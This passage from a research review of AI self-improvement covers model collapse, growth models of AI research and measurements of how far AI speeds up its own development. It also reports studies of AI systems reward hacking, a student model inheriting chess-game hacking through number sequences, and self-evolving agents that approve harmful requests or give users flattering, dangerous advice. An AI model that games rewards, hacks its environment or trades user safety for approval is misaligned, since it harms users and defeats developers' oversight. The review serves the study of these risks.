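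In the models trained with inoculation prompts, a similar prompt could trigger the misbehaviour, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, conditions closer to the reinforcement learning that AI companies use. Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial datasets of finished answers, so their percentages are probably a poor guide to commercial models. But their results show that a clean score on standard questions is weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

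*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt used in inoculation prompting with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted behaviour during training. The simplest version suppressed that behaviour strongly, but also lost more useful behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

All these methods require the developer to control the training in which the cheating occurs. A loop that runs for many rounds may also produce tricks that nobody thought to mention in a prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

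The documents seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept to this view when challenged. But it learned to cheat sooner than the original model and ended up more misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without reading the documents.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link the model had already learned between reward hacking and bad behaviour. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, the models did adopt those views after learning to cheat. When questioned, the model seemed in both cases to have accepted what the documents said, so its answers did not show how it would behave after the next round of training.

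## What successive generations lose and inherit

A self-improvement loop passes weights, training data, notes or code from one version of a system to the next. It can lose information that the first version had and carry over traits that nobody chose.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive generations of models train on data made by earlier ones. It can happen even if every step works as intended.

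Suppose real data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². Draw 100 samples and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures how far the samples lie from their own mean, and they cluster more tightly around that than around the true mean. With n samples in each generation, the expected variance after t generations is

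E[σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original.

A few runs with unusually large variances pull that average up, and the median run ends with about 13 per cent of its original variance. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, keeps the average at its original value indefinitely. The median run still falls to about 36 per cent because random changes compound. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the starting value.

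Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1, even with the corrected estimate. Rare items disappear first. If a word appears once in every 2,000 words and a model writes 1,000 words, there is a 61 per cent chance that the word never appears, leaving the next model no example of it to learn from.

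They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training on real encyclopedia text cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and each later model did the same. Later models predicted real text less well. They produced more of the most predictable text, but also some text that the first model would never have written. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, the decline was minor.

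The mathematical proof assumes that each generation trains only on data generated by the one before, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calls fully synthetic training. AI companies have no obvious reason to train this way, since they can keep their original data.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each generation with adding to it. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the error exactly. This table gives it as a multiple of the first generation's error:

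| Training data for generation n | Error | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | n | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | about 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | about 1.6 |

When data accumulate, generation n's new samples make up 1/n of the total, so their noise has 1/n of the effect on the fit and 1/n² of the effect on the squared error. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the loop runs. Simply making more synthetic data is less effective, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

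Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern. Their error rose when new stories replaced old ones and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The error of image models still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

Whether that counts as model collapse depends on the definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of these, including error that grows without limit, variance that shrinks to zero and the disappearance of particular kinds of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' guarantee is about the growth of error, and a model's error can stay bounded even if a particular kind of data, such as glasses, disappears from its output.

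The guarantee also assumes that nobody ever discards the original data and that the training set keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In that analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a model with only stable sources, but collapse spreads along any path from an unstable source.

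### Filtered data and the filter's mistakes

Most self-improvement loops filter their data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies loops in which an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. Filtering removes some of the random error but adds any bias the verifier has.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 12 and the verifier's estimates centre on 10.5. Training on accepted examples at first improves the model by moving its estimate from 12 towards 10.5. But repeated training settles at 10.5, so a model that started at 10.2 would get worse. In Yi and colleagues' linear model, a stricter verifier changes how quickly the estimate settles but not its final value.

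They also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered images. The resulting digits looked about as sharp as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degenerated.

The amount of training data in each round also matters. In the mathematical reasoning experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains, but some of those runs also declined after very long training, so filtering can delay a decline without preventing it.

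Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop with no outside information degrades, but that no practical system has to run that way. Nobody has established how much outside information is needed. Some theoretical evidence also suggests that training on generated data can be stable. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners settle on a structured set of data instead of collapsing. The networks in that study are much simpler than language models, so the result may not carry over.

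### Losing variety while every answer is correct

Keeping only correct answers can reduce the variety of methods a model uses, even if the filter makes no mistakes. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 70 per cent of the time and by method B 30 per cent of the time. Method A is right in 90 per cent of attempts and method B in 60 per cent. If the next model uses each method as often as it appears among the correct answers, method B's share falls from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent.

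Each round multiplies the ratio of method B to method A by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. After ten rounds, the model uses method B less than 1 per cent of the time. Every answer it trained on was correct, and its accuracy rose from 81 to nearly 90 per cent. But if a later problem can be solved only by method B, the model will rarely solve it.

Researchers can measure this loss with entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its answers evenly:

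H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers that use each method. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of methods, which falls from 1.84 to 1.04 in this example. Another measure, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, fell during the reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied.

Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in the limit, repeatedly selecting data by reward concentrates a model on the highest-scoring outputs, which maximizes expected reward but collapses variety. The range of problems can also narrow when one model sets them for another. Chen and colleagues describe problem-setters converging on a small range of problems that earn the reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn.

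### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filters remove content that someone thought to look for. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with open models:

1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves, say, wolves.
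2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model, which never sees the prompt about wolves, trains on 10,000 of these sequences.
5. Researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. In the strongest run with its default instructions, the share rose to 50.4 per cent. Removing those instructions during testing lowered it to 12.9 per cent.

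The usual explanation is that a model's favourite animal and its choice of "random" numbers depend partly on the same weights, so a change that makes it prefer wolves also slightly alters the numbers it chooses. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers most easily through a similar change, so it acquires the preference too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect relies mostly on the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers.

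This explanation applies only if the teacher and student share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting model is necessary for transfer.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions. They trained many students on number sequences and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

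| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control (per cent) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

A shared starting model therefore greatly helps transfer but is not strictly required. Much of the signal can also be as simple as how often the teacher chose each number. Sequences that Tang and colleagues made up to match only those frequencies kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

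The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter they trained, and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a love of wolves. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. Another teacher cheated at chess in an environment where a model could win only by hacking the game. Its student tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

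These results matter for self-improvement because successive versions of a system often share a starting model, and transfer is strongest when they do. Removing suspicious text from the training data may not prevent this transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers one possible check that identifies acquired traits from changes to the student's weights, without needing the training data.

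### Safety behaviour lost during self-improvement

An agent can also lose safety behaviour without a bad teacher. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflows (the order in which several agents or steps handle a task) and reported safety problems in all four cases.

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets its own coding problems. These models gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after training. They also tested two models every ten steps over a 200-step run and found that safety gradually declined. A separate agent, which learned to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

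The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired software over three rounds and saved strategies from that work. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The figures compare the agent before the first round and after the third, so they don't show whether each round made the rates worse.

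An agent can also learn from its memory to seek approval. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past shortcuts had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased users, and it told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned the best feedback over the one that served the user or the business. The histories were invented to elicit this behaviour, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often it happens in use.

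Agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93 per cent of the time. The second result mainly reflects poor judgement of outside code, which would be a problem even for an agent that never improved itself.

Later studies mostly find the same risk, though the effect is often smaller. *SEABench* (2026) gave agents the same tasks before and after self-improvement. They failed on safety in 833 of 3,435 attempts (24 per cent) before and 1,105 (32 per cent) after. The tasks came from a search for failures, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

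*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills. Saving skills made agents more useful in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. An agent that completes a task by an unsafe route can save the unsafe step along with the useful ones. The harm recurs only if the agent later retrieves and uses that skill, which happened less often than saving it.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that most of the damage occurred in a small number of runs, so average performance could improve while some agents got much worse. Safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of improvements that the system missed from zero to 16.5 per cent.

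### Does misalignment compound?

Anthropic has warned that "misalignment present in today's models" could compound through self-improvement. Chen and colleagues consider this concern substantive, because a loop that rewards its own confident mistakes can amplify them, and researchers have already seen this at small scale.

To compound, a fault has to do more than survive. Let m be the rate of some misaligned behaviour, a the factor by which one generation's rate carries over to the next, and b the amount that each new generation adds. A simple model is

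next m = a × m + b

If a is 0.5 and b is 2 percentage points, the rate levels off at 4 per cent. If a is 1.2 and b is zero, a rate of 1 per cent grows to about 6 per cent in ten generations and keeps accelerating until something stops it. Only the second case compounds, although the rate also rises in the first if it starts below 4 per cent.

The chess experiment gives a rough value for a. The teacher tried to hack in every game and the student in 58.3 per cent, so the student inherited about 53 per cent of the teacher's increase over the original model's hacking rate. If every generation passed on the same fraction, the trait would fade, and the third student in the line would hack in about 24 per cent of games. But Dubiński and colleagues tested only one step from teacher to student, and they did not select students for winning. A loop that kept the winners would favour hacking, because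 hacking was the only way to win, and this could push a above 1.

The closest evidence on long runs comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which tested agents every 20 steps as they added experiences to memory. Attacks became much more successful early on and then stayed at that level, and no model recovered its original safety. That looks more like the levelling-off case, but safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, so the plateau may not be permanent.

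Neither these runs nor Shao and colleagues' 200 training steps test the full claim, because the agents changed their own memory or weights but did not design and train a series of successors. To show compounding, an experiment would need to follow several generations and find that misaligned models produce successors more misaligned than themselves. Extending the present results to that case is extrapolation, and the observed loss of safety might instead come from training that neglects safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly argues that selection without safety constraints can cause drift, but that usefulness and safety need not conflict.

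Keeta's customer-service model is evidence that faults can also shrink over generations. After its first training on past conversations, it made more confirmed mistakes than the model it was built from, though it completed more simulated cases. Jiang and colleagues then reduced those mistakes over five rounds. The loop depended on outside checks that measured the quality of customer service, so a hidden preference or a tendency to misbehave outside customer service could have survived all five rounds.

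## When improvements compound and when they fade

Each improvement to an AI system can speed up the research behind the next one. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work. Improvements compound if the speed-up outweighs the added difficulty, and fade if it doesn't. Economists describe this balance with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995.

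### The growth model

Let A be software quality, meaning how much useful work AI software gets out of a fixed set of computers, and let R be research effort. In the model,

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort, which is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

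Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as good, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the model gives:

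| r | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last | 78 months | 363 months |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 3.4 months | 70 months |

At r = 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that software quality becomes infinite after about 93 months.

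Growth of this kind can become infinite only in the model. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite natural systems it usually meets some obstacle long before then, and the curve flattens into an S shape. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten in AI research.

The model also implies that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, extra copies of a sub-superhuman system may not make up for an ability that every copy lacks.

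### Work that AI does not speed up

The growth model above assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does 80 per cent of the work on a 100-day project and does it ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would take 20 days, a fivefold speed-up. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training for the same reason.

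If people keep doing a fixed share of the work, research effort has a ceiling, and progress eventually slows however good the software gets. Improvements can keep compounding only if the human share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli shows that this isn't enough, because automating more tasks spreads the same computers over more work. AI also has to do more research with each unit of computing.

He estimates both rates from recent trends. For the human share, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. Each rate has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1:

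| Condition | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over human tasks fast enough | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| AI research per unit of computing rises fast enough | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He says this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support such an estimate. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

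The first estimate may be too optimistic. It assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, and its spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR uses for testing. Choosing a research direction can take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of well-specified programming.

### The case for compounding

The best-known argument that improvements could compound comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They conclude that if AI systems could fully automate AI research, progress could accelerate without any more chips. Past research effort has improved AI algorithms fast enough to suggest that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, may be above 1.

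Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, r is 2. According to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Other central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these, only the language model estimate has an uncertainty range entirely above 1.

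These figures come from years when companies were also buying many more chips. If the extra chips made researchers more productive, an estimate that counts only researchers as research effort overstates their contribution, and r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

Eth and Davidson also consider two practical obstacles. Training a new model takes months, and testing ideas can require experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think there may be ways around both, because better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient, and AI researchers might keep making them faster. This is plausible, but it depends on how well clever planning can replace computing power.

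### Can more researchers make up for a fixed number of chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing, an elasticity of 2.58 means companies use about six times as much computing per researcher (2^2.58 ≈ 6). An elasticity of zero means the ratio stays the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing.

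If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model:

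| How the model counts computing for research | Elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Total calculations | 2.58 | Researchers can replace computing |
| Number of experiments at the size of the company's largest models | −0.10 | Researchers cannot replace experiments |

A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The answers differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies used far more calculations per employee, which suggests that they were replacing labour with computing. Experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly, but wages still became a smaller share of spending, which suggests that companies couldn't use more staff to avoid the experiments.

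Which of these models to use depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at full size. The evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun is mixed.

The data can't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that they co-wrote, cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of its research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

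The more favourable estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

### Delay and lost improvements

In the growth model, every improvement helps with research immediately. Real improvements have to pass tests and reach the next version of the system, and some never do. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds both complications and derives a measure similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

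R = χa / σ

In this formula, R no longer means research effort. The gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If the full gain reaches the next system, R equals r in the growth model.

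Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half the gain gets through, R is 0.75 and the effect fades. If 80 per cent gets through, R is 1.2 and the effect compounds, even though the AI is no more capable. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it differs from loop closure. χ can be high at a company whose staff review every change, if they do so quickly and well, and low in a fully automatic loop if most of its changes fail.

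Delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast gains can compound. Even when research is very fast, a gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes almost two years to double, and extra researchers or chips can't shorten that time unless they shorten the cycle. Any delay also prevents the infinite growth at 93 months, which requires improvements to feed back into research instantly.

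R is hard to infer from the speed of progress. A company that buys many more chips can improve its models quickly while R is below 1, and progress may look ordinary when R has just passed 1. R can also fall below 1 again as easy improvements run out, until a new approach makes more available.

Companies can also compound one another's gains. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and gains at either one add 0.4 at the other through shared ideas and tools. Neither company's gains would compound alone, but the combined R is 1.1, so measuring each company separately would miss the effect.

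Burtsev's paper explains what to measure but provides no measurements, and its scenarios use assumed values for a, χ and σ. In one scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback shortens the assumed time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21. This shows that feedback can speed up progress without compounding, though the date is not a forecast.

### Was the feedback strong enough in 2026?

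Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies the return to research by two other factors:

return to research × productivity gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

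Making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 index points. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. For improvements to compound, each index point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

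4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the work of people, while research also depends on experiments. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers used. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Another estimate in their paper puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, which would cut the threshold to about 7 per cent. But research inputs may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

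In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. The result from Cunningham and colleagues doesn't contradict Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, because they estimated the strength of the feedback at the time, while Tadepalli estimated where recent trends would eventually lead as AI takes over more research tasks.

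Even if the feedback became strong enough, the result might be only a "growth spurt". AI may help most with tasks that are easy to test, and some of those have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can at most double in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. Progress slows once those branches are bare, unless the robot also learns to reach higher.

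The computing available for training may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, so better algorithms might bring little benefit without more computing. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. A company with a fixed supply of chips might find algorithms that don't depend on larger models.

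### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different kind of threshold, inside the AI system itself. They build on the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines at least as complex as itself. He never defined this level exactly, but he showed that a machine can reproduce itself if it carries a description of itself.

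By analogy, the paper suggests that to keep improving itself without outside help, an AI system needs introspection, which it defines as the ability to simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose changes. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can use a complete description of its own code, and the paper constructs a program that simulates itself in this way. It concludes that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because they can monitor some of what they do but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings.

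The construction proves that introspective programs can exist. The paper's further claim, that a language model must become introspective before its improvements can compound, is a hypothesis, and the paper offers no way to measure how close a model is to that threshold. The paper attributes the early plateaus in self-improvement partly to a lack of introspection, but a lack of reliable outside feedback could also explain them.

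Earlier systems also give some reason to doubt the hypothesis, though they do not refute it, because it concerns fully autonomous improvement. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read the harness code they were changing but still depended on outside tests, which suggests that introspection is not enough to sustain gains. GPT-J improved through STaR without any description of its own weights, so useful gains may not require introspection.

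The paper also proves that no program can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement, so even an introspective system would sometimes need to test its changes. In Burtsev's model, by contrast, the threshold depends on the whole research process, including the people in it, so a company could pass it with models that cannot simulate themselves.

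## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

Improvements at an AI company compound only if AI speeds up its research enough. The figures that companies publish mostly measure something else. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

1. The share of code that AI writes.
2. Individual productivity, or how much more a person gets done with AI than without it.
3. The pace of capability gains, or how quickly a company's models improve.
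4. AI's effect on that pace, or how much more slowly the models would improve if the staff had no AI to help them.

The growth models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development. Nobody can observe this directly, because no AI company has an otherwise identical counterpart working without AI.

The share of code written by AI can rise without research going any faster. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 lines a week, and an AI tool then adds 4,000 lines of extra tests, charts and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, but if she didn't need the extra lines, her project finishes no sooner.

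Productivity can mislead in the same way. A researcher who used to make one chart a day might make twelve with AI and truthfully report working twelve times as fast, even though one chart was enough. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI and the speed-up on current work "relatively useless" measures because having AI changes what work a company does. Useful work may also have to wait for an experiment to finish.

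Models can also improve faster for reasons other than help from AI. A company may have bought more chips, hired more people or adopted a training method that a rival was already using.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Someone or something approved that code before it was merged, but the percentage doesn't show how much the code mattered to research.

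In September 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". This share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, which is a weakness because AI judges tend to favour their own work. If this bias were constant, it would distort the size of the share more than its trend.

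Even a perfectly accurate 26 per cent would not translate into a speed-up. Suppose the percentage measures how long the work would have taken people, and Claude does its part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude takes time and people have to check what it does.

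OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and a person had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

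OpenAI also published success rates for real tasks of different lengths inside the company. The technology writer Naam compares these with benchmark results in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure he raised above OpenAI's own to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The equivalent at Google is about nine minutes. Time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used, are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google.

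Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about three and four times. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a program has to mark the answers. His comparison doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about its intern, because a system can complete some days-long tasks with help and still fail too many half-hour tasks to reach an 80 per cent success rate.

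In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey in May, METR (2026) had similar complaints about its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

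### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace of capability gains, and AI's effect on it, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

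*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount, spending on AI agents over time, and internal documents on work AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

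METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project shared this view, but they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation is simple:

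speed-up = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

Anthropic's later rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later rate was about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch's original index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. If the rule also held for Anthropic's version, the time horizon would have doubled about every four months before October 2025 and about every two months afterwards.

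The estimate changes with the models included and the method of analysis:

| Estimate of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
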